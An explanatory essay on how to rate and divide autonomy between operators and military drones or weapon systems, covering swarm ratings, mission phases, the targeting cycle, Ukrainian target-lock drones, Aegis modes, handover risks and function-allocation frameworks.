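Averaging the scores of individual vehicles can badly misstate the autonomy of a swarm, a group of vehicles that coordinate with one another. Suppose each of six small drones can fly to a point, photograph it and report back. Used alone, each scores 3 for search because the operator has to choose every point. Shared software lets the group divide a valley into six strips, and if one drone fails, the other five divide its strip. The operator only has to name the valley. The drones' average individual score is still 3, but the group can search with almost no help.

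Researchers pursue this effect deliberately. In *Autonomous Cooperative Levels of Multiple-Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2024) write that work on networked vehicles aims to perform high-level missions with many simple, inexpensive machines.

Drones can share out the work by auction. When a new point needs a photograph, each drone broadcasts how long it would take to get there. If the bids are 40, 90 and 150 seconds and every drone follows the rule that the lowest bid wins, they all select the 40-second drone without a person or lead drone having to choose. But if jamming stops two drones from receiving each other's bids, both may set off for the same point. The group's autonomy therefore depends on radio links that a test of one drone would not check.

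An average can also overstate autonomy. Six drones might each score 9 for navigation while an operator still assigns every search area by hand. The Defense Science Board found in 2012 that commanders' staffs often matched dozens of vehicles to dozens of targets largely by hand, even though many vehicles could follow a route on their own.

Bae and colleagues rate the cooperation itself. They divide it into five steps and score each step 1 if a human is in the loop, 2 if on the loop and 3 if out of the loop. They illustrate the method with a hypothetical mission.

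| Step | Who does it in the example | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A: Divide the mission into tasks | The pilot | 1 |
| B: Check which vehicles suit which tasks | The pilot | 1 |
| C: Allocate the tasks | The vehicles, by auction | 3 |
| D: Put the tasks in order | The vehicles | 3 |
| E: Reallocate extra tasks | The vehicles, while the pilot monitors them | 2 |

Bae and colleagues write the result as A1-B1-C3-D3-E2, one of 243 possible profiles, and do not add up the levels. The pilot supervises from on the loop only in the last step, E, but a reader given just the mean, 2, would think this was true of every step. The full profile also shows a designer that more autonomy would have to come from steps A, B and E.

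The method covers only cooperation. Six camera drones and six armed drones could have identical profiles, so a commander would also need ratings for functions such as engagement.

The autonomy of a mixed team depends partly on how its members are connected, which neither kind of rating captures alone. For example, an unarmed scout drone might identify vehicles with little help, while a missile launcher can fire at any coordinates it receives but cannot identify anything. Neither can find and attack a lorry by itself. The pair can do so without a person if the scout sends coordinates straight to the launcher, but if an officer has to forward them, a human is in the loop for every attack. The scout and launcher have the same scores in both arrangements, so the team's profile needs a separate entry for the handover.

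Unarmed machines are worth rating too, because an armed machine may fire on the basis of their judgement. Boulanin and Verbruggen advised diplomats at the UN talks to examine collaborative operations, including swarming, as well as targeting. Engineers also have to specify which machines and people a rating covers. Williams notes that people use "system" for anything from a microchip to a whole national defence network. If an unarmed scout works with an armed machine under an officer, a rating of the scout alone, the pair, or the pair with the officer could each be correct.

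### When one figure is justified

Officials often have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a drone can fly a route unsupervised, whether a weapon needs an extra review, or whether one operator may run two aircraft. Each decision requires a threshold and a value to compare with it.

A reasonable argument for a single figure is that people who receive only a profile will still weigh the functions against one another, and may do so differently between cases without stating how. A published formula lets others check the result and dispute the weights. Williams also grants that simple scales are easy to write into policy, law and regulations.

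The formula should follow from the decision. The rules below are invented, and the last one uses the operator times assumed earlier.

| Decision | Rule | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the drone fly its route unsupervised? | Flight control and navigation must both score at least 8 | Yes | No |
| Does the drone need an extra weapons review? | Yes, if engagement scores 6 or more | No | Yes |
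| May one operator run two such drones? | Two drones must take no more than 30 minutes of each hour | Yes, at 24 minutes | No, at 40 minutes |

The flight rule uses the lower of two scores because a weakness in either function would require the operator to return. The review rule uses one function because the reviewers are concerned about attacks. Relabelling the levels does not affect either rule if officials also relabel the threshold. Only the workload rule uses a sum, and it sums minutes rather than levels.

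Goodhart's law applies to these thresholds too. The maker of drone B might avoid the review by adding a confirmation button and giving the operator half a second to respond, which could lower the engagement score to 5 while adding little human control. Officials who kept only the verdict would struggle to notice this. An overall mean would not help them either, because drone A and a drone that scores 6-6-6-6-5 both average 5.8.

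## How does autonomy vary across the phases of a mission?

A profile such as 9-9-8-2-1 gives each function one rating for the whole mission, but a function's autonomy often changes during the mission. A drone may hold its height unaided for nine hours and then need a pilot to land. Its flight-control rating is wrong for the landing, when it matters most. Engineers therefore also have to state when each rating applies.

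### The Defense Science Board's timeline

The Defense Science Board urged the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy and offered a replacement that included a mission timeline. The board divided a typical mission into initiation, implementation and termination, and asked what a machine could usefully do in each phase.

During initiation, before and just after launch, software can plan the route, prepare fallback plans and fly the take-off. It can also help planners specify which decisions the machine may make and within what bounds. During implementation, the main part of the mission, the machine can follow a series of waypoints. The Board also wanted it to watch for failed actions or changes that had made the plan obsolete, and then replan. During termination, the machine can fly home, land and start sorting the data it has collected.

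According to the Board, most of the Pentagon's effort had gone into routine tasks in the middle of a mission, such as following a planned route. The Board thought the armed services were neglecting proven technology for the start and end of a mission, including automatic take-off and landing. For example, it claimed that "30% of the costs of operating the Predator could be reduced" if the aircraft took off and landed automatically.

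That wording is ambiguous. For a unit that spends $10 million a year on operations, it could mean a saving of $3 million, or an unstated saving on $3 million of the spending. The Board gave no workings for either reading, so the figure is best treated as a rough claim that the savings would be large. That is plausible, even though take-off and landing take only minutes, because the US Air Force kept separate Predator crews near the runways to launch and recover the aircraft. The delay on a satellite link makes it hard to land an aircraft from another continent.

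The start and end of a mission can also be easier to automate than the middle. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020) describes a hypothetical underwater vehicle that has to visit several points in strong currents. In the semi-autonomous version, the vehicle departs, avoids collisions and returns by itself. The operator is needed only mid-mission, to decide how to rearrange the remaining visits if the vehicle falls behind schedule.

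The Board expected people and machines to exchange roles during a mission, depending on how complex the surroundings were and how quickly someone had to respond. But its three mission stages are too coarse to show these exchanges for an armed drone. "Implementation" would cover the example drone's transit, search and engagement phases, grouping an hour of level flight with a missile attack.

### From finding a target to checking the damage

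Armed forces already divide an attack into finer steps, known as F2T2EA: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *JP 3-60* (2018), the US armed forces' joint doctrine on targeting, sets out what each step needs and should produce. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Step | What it has to settle | The example drone and a lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Whether a detected object might be a target | Software marks a warm object under some trees |
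| Fix | What the object is, exactly where it is and how long it will be open to attack | The operator accepts the label "military lorry" and the drone calculates its position |
| Track | Where the object is now | The camera follows the lorry as it drives away |
| Target | Whether to attack, and by what means | The operator checks the rules of engagement and looks for civilians and friendly troops nearby |
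| Engage | Whether the order has reached the attacker, and whether anything has changed since | The operator releases the missile |
| Assess | Whether the attack worked | The camera films the damage |

The fourth step, "target", covers the decision to attack and the checks that lead to it, including compliance with the law of war, any restrictions on attacking the object and an estimate of the harm to civilians. According to *JP 3-60*, the find, fix, track and assess steps rely heavily on sensors and intelligence, while the target and engage steps require a lot of labour and decision-making. A force could therefore automate four of the six steps and leave most decisions to people.

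The steps of the "kill chain" do not always happen one after another. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* explains that staff may have only minutes to take a fleeting target through the whole process, so they may work on several steps at once and return to earlier ones. An aircraft with both sensors and weapons can find and fix a target almost simultaneously. Tracking continues until somebody has determined the effect of the attack, so it overlaps with every later step. Engineers therefore have to rate the autonomy of each step, because dividing a mission into periods of time would not separate the steps.

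Lundgren and Wood use the sequence to show that the same amount of autonomy matters more at some steps than at others. They consider it much less fraught for a machine to track a target that a person has identified than for a machine to find a target and then pass the tracking to a person. In the first case, a person has judged what the object is from their own understanding of the situation, and the machine only has to keep its camera on it. In the second, the software selects a candidate before the person is involved, and the person may never see the objects it passed over or know why it picked this one.

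The distinction holds only while the machine keeps its target in view. Suppose the lorry drives into a tunnel and, 20 seconds later, two similar lorries come out. Under *JP 3-60*, a force that loses a track will probably have to repeat the fix step and may have to return to the find step. Software that follows whichever lorry looks more like the first has made a new identification, even if its designers call the feature "tracking". A rating for tracking should therefore specify which kinds of interruption the machine may handle on its own and which require a person to confirm the target again.

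### Ukrainian drones in the final approach

Ukrainian forces use this kind of tracking because Russian jamming often cuts the radio link shortly before impact. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* (Spain, August 2026) reports on a Business Insider interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment. He said many of Ukraine's drones have a "target lock". The operator finds and marks the target on the video feed, and the software then keeps the drone pointed at it for the last seconds of the flight, even if the link is lost.

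A drone can also lose its link without enemy interference. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian account of the same interview, gives the example of the Hornet, a strike drone that communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal. Its antenna can lose the satellite in a steep dive.

The Vietnamese VTC News report *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one such attack, on a warehouse where Russian drone operators were thought to be hiding. Jamming had already brought down two ordinary drones. The third was a Bumblebee, a small four-rotor drone with its own guidance software. The pilot's navigator confirmed the building by comparing the camera picture with a digital map. The pilot said "locked" and flipped a switch, and the drone dived. It lost all contact near the ground but still hit the outer wall. According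 to the manufacturer's documents, the Bumblebee had flown more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025, but that count does not show how many hit the target the pilot had chosen.

In these attacks, people find and fix the target and decide to strike, while the machine tracks the target and finishes the engagement. *JP 3-60* directs forces to keep checking the identification throughout an engagement, in case a change on the ground affects the decision to attack. If a bus stops beside the warehouse after the link drops, nobody can call off the drone. The risk is fairly small in a ten-second dive but would be much larger if the drone flew alone for ten minutes.

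Other Ukrainian systems have automated more than the final approach. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones smuggled close to them in lorries, and claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. According to Dnes.bg, Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route and set off their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. People had presumably chosen the bases and the types of aircraft beforehand, but the software on those drones had to recognise the aircraft on its own.

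*Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, quotes an expert who described a further step, in which an operator guides the drone to an area and the drone, once out of contact, starts to search for and identify a target. The expert expected operators to remain involved for some time, because an error on a long autonomous flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops. Zhluktenko also said that people still play a significant part in every deployed system, particularly in choosing targets. He works for one of the armies concerned, so independent evidence would be useful.

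Evidence that no person marked a drone's target is hard to get from its wreck. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer and readable object-recognition software in the remains of a Russian drone. Investigators can learn from such code what kinds of object a drone could recognise, but to rule out a human choice of target they would also need a record of the radio link or of the operator's commands.

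### The example drone, phase by phase

The earlier description of the example drone covered ordinary flight. A fuller account also has to cover takeoff, landing and the attack, and can use a table with functions in rows and mission phases in columns. "Machine" means that the drone performs the function without direction from the operator, even if the operator is watching. "Shared" means that the drone and the operator both contribute to the result. "Human" means that the operator makes all the decisions, even if software steadies the controls.

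| Function | Launch | Transit | Search | Engagement | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight control | Shared | Machine | Machine | Machine | Shared |
| Navigation | Human | Machine | Machine | Shared | Machine |
| Search | Off | Machine | Shared | Shared | Off |
| Target identification | Off | Off | Shared | Human | Off |
| Engagement | Off | Off | Off | Human | Off |

At launch, the operator draws the corridor and lifts the drone off the runway. The software takes over flying at 150 metres. During transit, the software marks objects beside the route and stores them for later. In the search phase, the operator also moves the camera and accepts or rejects the labels the software proposes. Once an attack is likely, the operator chooses where the drone fires from and examines the object again without relying on the label. The drone then flies itself home, and the operator lands it.

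Each column shows what the operator has to attend to in one phase. During transit the operator only has to supervise, and could perhaps watch a second drone as well, but during engagement the operator is needed for four of the five functions. Each row shows where control of one function passes between the operator and the drone. This happens twice for flight control, three times for navigation, and once each for search and target identification, which makes seven handovers to design and test.

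The table can also show gaps in a design. If the radio link fails on the way home, the drone can find its base but cannot land, because landing needs the operator. Adding automatic landing would close this gap and change one cell in the table.

The cells need to record who does the work as well as what the system can do. Atyabi and colleagues applied a metric from the Draper Laboratory, an American engineering centre, to three hypothetical underwater vehicles: one autonomous, one semi-autonomous and one controlled by a person. All three got the same result, because the metric counts a capability whether it comes from software or from an operator using a good communications link.

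### Why the share of time misleads

The percentage of the mission during which the machine is in control is a poor summary of such a table, because it doesn't show whether a person or the machine decides to attack. Suppose a drone flies for 600 minutes and a person acts only during the 5-minute engagement, choosing the target and releasing the weapon. The machine is in control for 99.2% of the mission but decides no attack. If a pilot instead controls the drone for 595 minutes and software takes over for the engagement, picking the target and firing, the figure falls to 0.8% even though the machine now decides every attack.

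Machines that do quite different things can also have the same percentage. A small attack drone might fly for 20 minutes under a pilot's control and use a target lock for the last 10 seconds.

| Mission | Machine's share of the time | Who decides to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 600 minutes; a person acts only in the 5-minute engagement | 99.2% | The person |
| 600 minutes; the machine acts only in the 5-minute engagement and picks the target | 0.8% | The machine |
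| 20 minutes; the pilot marks the target and the machine guides the last 10 seconds | 0.8% | The person |

The figure depends partly on how far the drone flies. If the second drone moved to a base so remote that its mission lasted 1,200 minutes, the machine's share would halve to 0.4%, although the attacks would be the same. Giving every phase equal weight removes this effect but not the main fault, which is that the scores rank the drones the wrong way round for anyone worried about who decides to fire. The first drone would score 80%, because its machine is in control in four of the five phases, and the second would score 20%.

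The first drone's software can influence the attacks even though it decides none of them. If it detects 400 vehicles during the search and shows the operator 12, the operator can choose only among those 12. This influence is the reason to rate searching and identification separately from engagement. The percentage does not measure it, because the figure would be 99.2% whether the software showed the operator 12 vehicles or all 400.

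Shares of time are more useful for planning crews, but they can still mislead. A Predator spent very little of its flight taking off and landing, yet somebody had to be near the runway for both.

### What moves control during a mission

In a simple design, control passes between the operator and the machine at fixed points, such as the end of take-off. Engineers use the term adjustable autonomy for designs in which the division of work can change in response to events. Human-factors researchers have separate methods for deciding whether the operator or the machine should perform a function.

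The operator can change the mode, as the Bumblebee's pilot did with a switch. The operator then chooses when control passes and knows that it has. But changing modes is itself a task, and an operator who is too busy to fly the drone may also be too busy to hand over control.

Preset rules avoid this by fixing the conditions in advance. The example drone's software might take over navigation above 150 metres and hand it back to the operator within 2 kilometres of the runway. Testers can check such rules before the flight, and operators can learn them. But the people who write the rules have to foresee the situations in which they will apply, and a rule written for a clear runway may work badly if another aircraft has just crashed there.

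A third design reacts to the operator's workload. For instance, the software could take over the search camera when six messages are waiting for an answer. If it handed the camera back as soon as the number fell below six, control might switch back and forth every few seconds, so a sensible designer would have it wait until only two were left. A harder problem is that the software takes over when the operator is least likely to notice. Designers can reduce the risk by listing the functions that a workload trigger may transfer. On the example drone, the list could include pointing the camera but would have to exclude releasing the missile.

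When the radio link fails, control passes to the drone at a moment nobody chose, so designers have to decide beforehand what it will do in each phase. The Defense Science Board listed automatic return to base after a loss of communications as a proven capability that the services underused. For the example drone, reasonable rules would be to continue for ten minutes during transit in case the link recovers, to return to base if the link fails during the search, and to cancel an attack if the missile has not been fired.

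A commander can allow a drone to choose its own targets when its communications link fails, but enemy jamming or a hill that blocks the signal then determines when it starts doing so. A target lock avoids most of this problem because a person marks the target before the link fails.

### A ship whose crew selects the mode

The crew of a ship with Aegis, the American ship-based air-defence system, can set it so that a person must act before it fires each missile. They can also enter criteria for a threat, such as speed, height and direction, and let the system fire at whatever meets them unless somebody intervenes. American destroyers equipped with Aegis defended themselves and merchant ships against missiles and drones in the Red Sea from 2023.

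A captain might want the automatic setting because missiles can arrive faster than the crew can approve shots at them. A missile flying just above the waves at 300 metres per second arrives about 67 seconds after the ship's radar first detects it at 20 kilometres. If the crew need 15 seconds to assess and approve each shot, they can deal with four such missiles in 60 seconds, but a fifth detected at the same time would arrive before they had finished.

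On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, an Aegis ship could go from level 5 to level 6 for engagement within five minutes, with no change to its equipment. Rating Aegis for engagement therefore requires knowing which mode the crew has selected.

The automatic mode moves the human decision to an earlier phase. The crew judge a description of objects that have not yet appeared, so they have less information than if they judged each object as it approached. A rule that covers anything low, fast and heading for the ship would exclude a cruising airliner but could include a friendly jet returning at 80 metres with a broken radio. A crew can reduce the risk by setting narrow criteria and switching the mode off once the danger has passed, so a full description of the ship's autonomy should include the criteria and how long they remain in force.

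### Risks at handover

A person who takes control from a machine in the middle of a mission has to notice the request, understand the situation and act. Suppose these steps take the example drone's operator 4, 10 and 3 seconds. At 60 metres per second, the drone covers just over a kilometre in those 17 seconds, so a warning 500 metres before an obstacle comes too late. An operator who has been busy with another aircraft may need 30 seconds, in which the drone travels 1.8 kilometres. The problem is worse when the drone is very reliable, because its operator has had little reason to keep watching it, which Endsley calls the automation conundrum.

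A handover can also fail because the controls at the receiving console are in the wrong position. In April 2006, a Predator B patrolling for the US border service crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after one of the two ground consoles locked up and the pilot transferred control to the other. At the second console, the lever that would now control the engine had been adjusting the camera, and its position cut off the fuel. Nobody was hurt. Both consoles and the aircraft could have passed separate tests, because the danger arose only when control switched between the consoles.

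Sometimes it is unclear whether the operator or the drone is in control. If the example drone's link fails for three seconds, the drone may start its automatic return and continue it after the link recovers. An operator who has not noticed the change will get no response from the controls and may push them harder. If the drone then hands back control while the stick is hard over, it will roll sharply. Pilots of crewed aircraft guard against such confusion by announcing a transfer aloud and waiting for the other pilot to confirm it. A drone can follow the same practice if it displays who has control, prompts the operator to acknowledge a transfer, and does something safe, such as circling, until the operator responds.

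A person may also have formal control without having the time or information to use it. The Defense Science Board linked friendly-fire deaths to new ways that more autonomous systems can fail, and cited a study of the Patriot, a ground-based air-defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the crew fired.

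The Board also warned that units may shift the risk or the blame for an unmanned system onto one another, and that people may attribute a system's failure to "human error". A log that records every change of control, with its time and cause, makes both harder. Testers could also use it to see which handovers happen often enough to be worth practicing.

### Uncrewed wingmen

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters, will need many such handovers. Its first two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, both flew for the first time in 2025. Anduril described its aircraft's early flights as semi-autonomous, meaning that the software flew a planned mission and landed on command while an operator watched and nobody steered with a stick and throttle. Air Force officials have said that people will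 still decide whether to use weapons.

On that description, a table for these aircraft would have "machine" in the flight control row from take-off to landing, as the Defense Science Board had wanted for the Predator, and "human" in the engagement row. The rows between them are harder to fill in because they depend on how much of the search and identification a fighter pilot can do while flying another aircraft.

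*Aligning for advantage* (Davis, 2025), an Australian study, describes an imagined operation in 2035 in which a crewed F-35A and several of Australia's uncrewed MQ-28A Ghost Bats "scout, jam and strike in concert" over the Arafura Sea. The three jobs make different demands on the pilot. The Ghost Bats could scout for an hour with little attention and jam a radar under a preset rule, but each strike would need a decision from somebody who knew what the scouting had found. Davis does not specify who approves each strike.

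The pilot would probably be busiest at that moment, since the enemy aircraft or missiles that make a strike urgent also threaten the F-35A. A workload trigger could shift the tasks of positioning the jets and pointing their sensors from the pilot to the machine. If it also shifted identification, the pilot might have ten seconds to approve an attack on an object that only the machine had examined, much as the Patriot crew did. Designers could instead give the decision to a second person, in another aircraft or on the ground, but this would add a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and a handover between two people who have seen different parts of the mission.

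## How should cognitive functions be divided between machine and operator?

Function allocation means deciding which functions the machine performs, which the operator performs and which they share. For an uncrewed wingman, designers must decide, for example, whether a fighter pilot, a second officer or the software should identify targets. *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*, a review from Idaho National Laboratory, starts with two questions: must the machine do everything, for instance for safety, and could it? If either answer is no, designers have to divide the work. Both answers are no for the example drone, because its owners want a person to release the missile and its software mislabels some vehicles.

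The Defense Science Board found in 2012 that designers of military systems had implicitly made many of the decisions about which cognitive functions to assign to the machine and which to the operator, without examining how those decisions would affect users or the cost of staff, training and maintenance.

### Fitts's list

In 1951 a group led by the American psychologist Paul Fitts, advising on the future of air traffic control, listed the kinds of work that people did better than machines and the kinds that machines did better.

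| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly and then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
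| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

To use the list, designers write down the system's functions, match each one to the entries it resembles, and assign it to the operator or the machine, whichever is better at those entries. For the example drone, flight control would go to the machine because it is repetitive and needs quick responses, and target identification would go to the operator because it depends on patterns and judgement. Researchers call this kind of list MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at".

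Some of the table's entries are out of date. Computers now store far more than anyone can remember, and software finds some patterns that people miss. Designers can update those entries, but it is harder to fix the table's static division of functions, which is the same for a rested operator as for an exhausted one. The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan objected as early as 1963 that people and machines complement each other, and that designers should not compare them as alternatives for the same job.

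Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* that counting who does what cannot work, because the real effects of automation are qualitative. Automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, but a designer who moves a function between operator and machine assumes that the rest of the operator's job stays the same.

Suppose the example drone's operator used to watch its video for a full hour. New software marks 40 objects in that hour of video, and each takes 15 seconds to check, so it appears to save the operator 50 minutes. But the operator now has to learn what the software tends to miss and decide how far to trust it. The operator also knows less about the valley. Watching all morning might have revealed that one grey lorry stopped at every village to deliver bread. An operator who sees 40 separate pictures has to judge the lorry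 by its shape.

This objection is strong for functions that share information, such as searching and identifying, but weaker for holding a set height, which software can take over with little effect on how the operator judges a target. Comparing abilities is also still a sensible first check, since neither the machine nor the operator should be given a function it cannot perform. Dekker and Woods would replace the comparison with the question "How do we make them get along together?" That is a better starting point for a designer, but it does not yet provide a procedure for dividing functions.

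### Rating four stages separately

Two years earlier, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, had accepted that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They kept the idea of allocation but split each function into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Designers set the level of automation for each stage independently, from fully manual to fully automatic. The stages resemble the columns of Clough's chart, but Clough tied all four entries in a row to one number.

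Designers first choose a provisional level for each stage. They then check what it would do to the operator, using four primary criteria:

- mental workload;
- awareness of the situation;
- complacency, which means relying on the machine so much that one stops checking it;
- loss of skill.

If a level does badly on any of these, they change it and check again. Next they apply secondary criteria, mainly how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would do. They repeat these steps until the levels stop changing, and may end with an acceptable range instead of a single level.

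Parasuraman and colleagues used air traffic control as their main example. They accepted high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information, provided that the automation was reliable. For making decisions, they accepted high levels only when the risk was low. Otherwise, they thought the computer should at most suggest an option to the controller.

The reliability criterion needs care, because software with a high accuracy rate can still make many errors. Suppose the example drone's software correctly labels 90% of military lorries and 90% of civilian ones, and a valley contains 10 military lorries and 90 civilian ones. The software labels 9 of the military lorries correctly, but it also labels 9 of the civilian lorries as military. Half of the lorries it labels as military are therefore civilian, so 90% accuracy does not justify automatic labelling.

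The main objection is to the stages, which come from a model of how a person processes information. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, resulting in a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. They also agree that the outcome probably depends on more than information processing.

The stages could overlap. An operator who suspects that a lorry is carrying missiles will want to check how low it sits on its wheels, so a tentative decision determines which information to acquire next. If the software controls the camera and has already moved on to another object, a high level of automation in acquiring information (the first stage) hinders the operator in making the decision (the third).

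### From ratings to requirements at NASA

When NASA engineers began to design flight-management software for a new crewed spacecraft, they looked for an existing way to decide how autonomous it should be. In *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (2003), Proud, Hart and Mrozinski wrote that earlier researchers had assumed every system should strive for complete autonomy, and had not asked how autonomous each function should be.

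Their method uses the eight-level scales for observing, orienting, deciding and acting mentioned earlier. People who know a function well answer a questionnaire about it. One group of questions produces a trust limit, the highest level at which the respondents would rely on the software. Another produces a cost-benefit limit, above which more autonomy would cost more than it was worth. The lower of the two limits becomes the level for that function. Each level has a written description, so engineers can turn it into a testable requirement.

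Suppose a team applies the "act" scale to the example drone's detours. At level 3, the software acts once a person approves. At level 4, it gives the person a fixed time to veto the action, and at level 5 that time varies with the situation. If the trust limit is 5 and the cost-benefit limit is 4, the team assigns the function level 4, and the requirement might read: "The software shall display each detour for 20 seconds before flying it, and shall cancel it if the operator objects."

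If trust is the lower limit, spending on testing or clearer displays might justify a higher level of autonomy later, but more trust would not raise the level if cost-benefit is the lower limit.

NASA developed the questionnaire into a Function-specific Level of Autonomy and Automation Tool for its Crew Exploration Vehicle, which had to rendezvous and dock with other spacecraft automatically. *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions*, a thesis on that vehicle, justifies this effort by noting that studies of spacecraft development often identify the division of decision-making authority between people and computers as a major factor in cost, safety and mission success.

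The answers are still opinions, and they may come from people who have never used the software because nobody has built it yet. A more serious fault is that the method rates each function separately. Giving the operator 20 seconds to veto may be reasonable for a detour, a change of search area or a switch to another radio channel. But if all three notices appear together, the operator has 20 seconds to make three decisions and can't make them properly.

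### Three echelons of command

The Defense Science Board wanted designers to consider everyone who uses a system, not only the operator. It proposed a framework to replace levels of autonomy, the first part of which is an "echelon view" that sorts cognitive functions by the rank of the person responsible. The uses of software in the last column are invented.

| Echelon | People | Main cognitive functions | A possible use of software |
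|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Pilot or sensor operator | Controlling the vehicle and its sensors, communicating, watching for faults | Flying the example drone between waypoints |
| Section | Section or team leader | Planning and replanning the mission, coordinating several vehicles | Proposing which of four drones should search which valley |
| Mission | Mission commander and staff | Understanding the wider situation, planning for it, preparing for contingencies | Sorting the reports of 30 drones by urgency |

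Designers can assign each function to a person, a computer or both. Making these assignments reveals work that people still do and nobody has thought of automating. The Board found that the armed services had concentrated on the vehicle echelon, while proven software for mission planning, contingency planning, fault detection and managing communications went largely unused.

The Board's example was a small drone that soldiers carry. Two people usually operated it, one flying and the other watching the raw video, sometimes for hours. The Board thought that existing software could let one soldier run several such drones part-time. The soldier would name a class of object and a region. The software would calculate a flight path from the aircraft's performance, the camera's field of view and the terrain, and would alert the soldier when it detected something. The soldier would spend less time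 on the job, and the work would change from that of the vehicle echelon to part of a section leader's.

Automating one echelon can leave the bottleneck in another. *Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems and HADR*, a presentation by Murphy, a co-chair of the Board's task force, applies the framework to the 2021 collapse of a block of flats in Surfside, Florida. Rescue squads made about 600 drone flights there, for four general purposes. Only the mapping flights were autonomous, and people still had to process the results by hand. Murphy observes that flying was easy but processing the data quickly enough to share it was hard. The squads preferred a reliable, general-purpose drone that was easier to carry, operate and recharge to the American model with the most advanced obstacle avoidance.

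### The Board's five trade-offs

The framework also lists five ways adding autonomy can improve one aspect of a system but damage another. The Board compares autonomy to a balloon that expands what a system can do, and warns that neglecting a trade-off may burst it.

*Fitness* is the balance between the best performance in expected conditions and resilience to unexpected ones. Planners expected to keep 20 American surveillance drones on patrol at once, but commanders liked the results and came to demand 85 around the clock. The system was not designed for that many, and quite often 170 people came to support a single patrol. At that rate, 85 patrols would have needed 14,450 people.

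For *plans*, designers weigh efficiency against thoroughness. Software saves computing time by assuming that the situation has not changed since the plan was made. The example drone might search only the roads in its valley because lorries rarely leave them. If the enemy moves its lorries into the fields, the drone will follow its plan and miss them. A more thorough design would use part of the flight to check whether the lorries were still on the roads.

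*Impact* is about whether to concentrate decisions in one place or distribute them among several units. The Board notes that an aircraft may need more autonomy on board for stealth missions. An aircraft that keeps radio silence cannot ask for instructions, and its commander has a harder time coordinating it with the others.

*Perspectives* are local or global. A drone's camera gives an excellent view of one street, but somebody has to fit that view into a picture of the whole battle. According to the Board, growth in Predator data raised the number of analysts needed by 30%, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on the ground.

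*Responsibility* covers conflicts between short-term and long-term goals. The Board's example is the Predator's manual take-offs and landings, a short-term task that drew people's attention away from the mission.

This framework helps reviewers ask good questions, but it does not show designers how to answer them. It has no unit for resilience and no rule for deciding how much efficiency to give up. The Board called it a "candidate" and a point of departure, and the draft is rough in places. For example, one list in the report swaps the definitions of impact and perspectives given in the table that follows.

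Husar and Stracener tried to make this more exact in *Autonomous System Reference Framework and Early Design Decisions*. They derived ten numbered requirements from the Board's text and proposed treating system autonomy as a vector with two components, machine automation and human interaction. A design passes if the vector's length reaches a minimum threshold. With a threshold of 1, a system with 0.6 for automation and 0.8 for interaction just passes, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, but so does a system with 0 for automation and 1 for interaction. The length therefore measures whether the person and machine together can do the mission. That is useful to know, but autonomy is an odd name for it. The length also reduces the design to one figure again, although the vector's angle still shows how the work is divided.

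### Five requirements for an allocation

Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett reviewed the research on allocation in *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* (2014). They distinguish taskwork, the functions a team needs to reach its goals, from teamwork, the functions created by dividing the work. If the drone's operator identifies a lorry without help, there is only taskwork. If software proposes a label for the lorry, the team also has to display the proposal, notice it, answer it and record the answer, all of which is teamwork. Feigh and Pritchett set five requirements, which apply to "agents", meaning both people and machines.

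1. *Each agent must be capable of each function it receives.* This is what remains of Fitts's list. Software that cannot recognise a lorry under a tarpaulin should not have to.
2. *Each agent must be capable of all its functions together.* Suppose that in a busy minute the operator has to check two labels and a detour, at 20 seconds each, and answer a 15-second message. This comes to 75 seconds of work, although the operator can do every item.
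3. *The team must be able to carry out the allocation with reasonable teamwork.* If software zooms the camera while the operator points it, each will constantly disturb the other. One of them should do both.
4. *The allocation must suit the dynamics of the work.* Software that analyses pictures in ten-minute batches is useless to an operator if lorries cross the valley in two.
5. *The allocation must result from deliberate decisions.* Engineers who automate whatever they can, and leave the rest to the operator, have not designed the operator's job at all.

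Teamwork also increases when the machine has authority over a function but the operator is responsible for the outcome. If a drone may change its route without approval but the operator must answer for any collision, a prudent operator will check every change, which adds a monitoring function missing from the designers' list.

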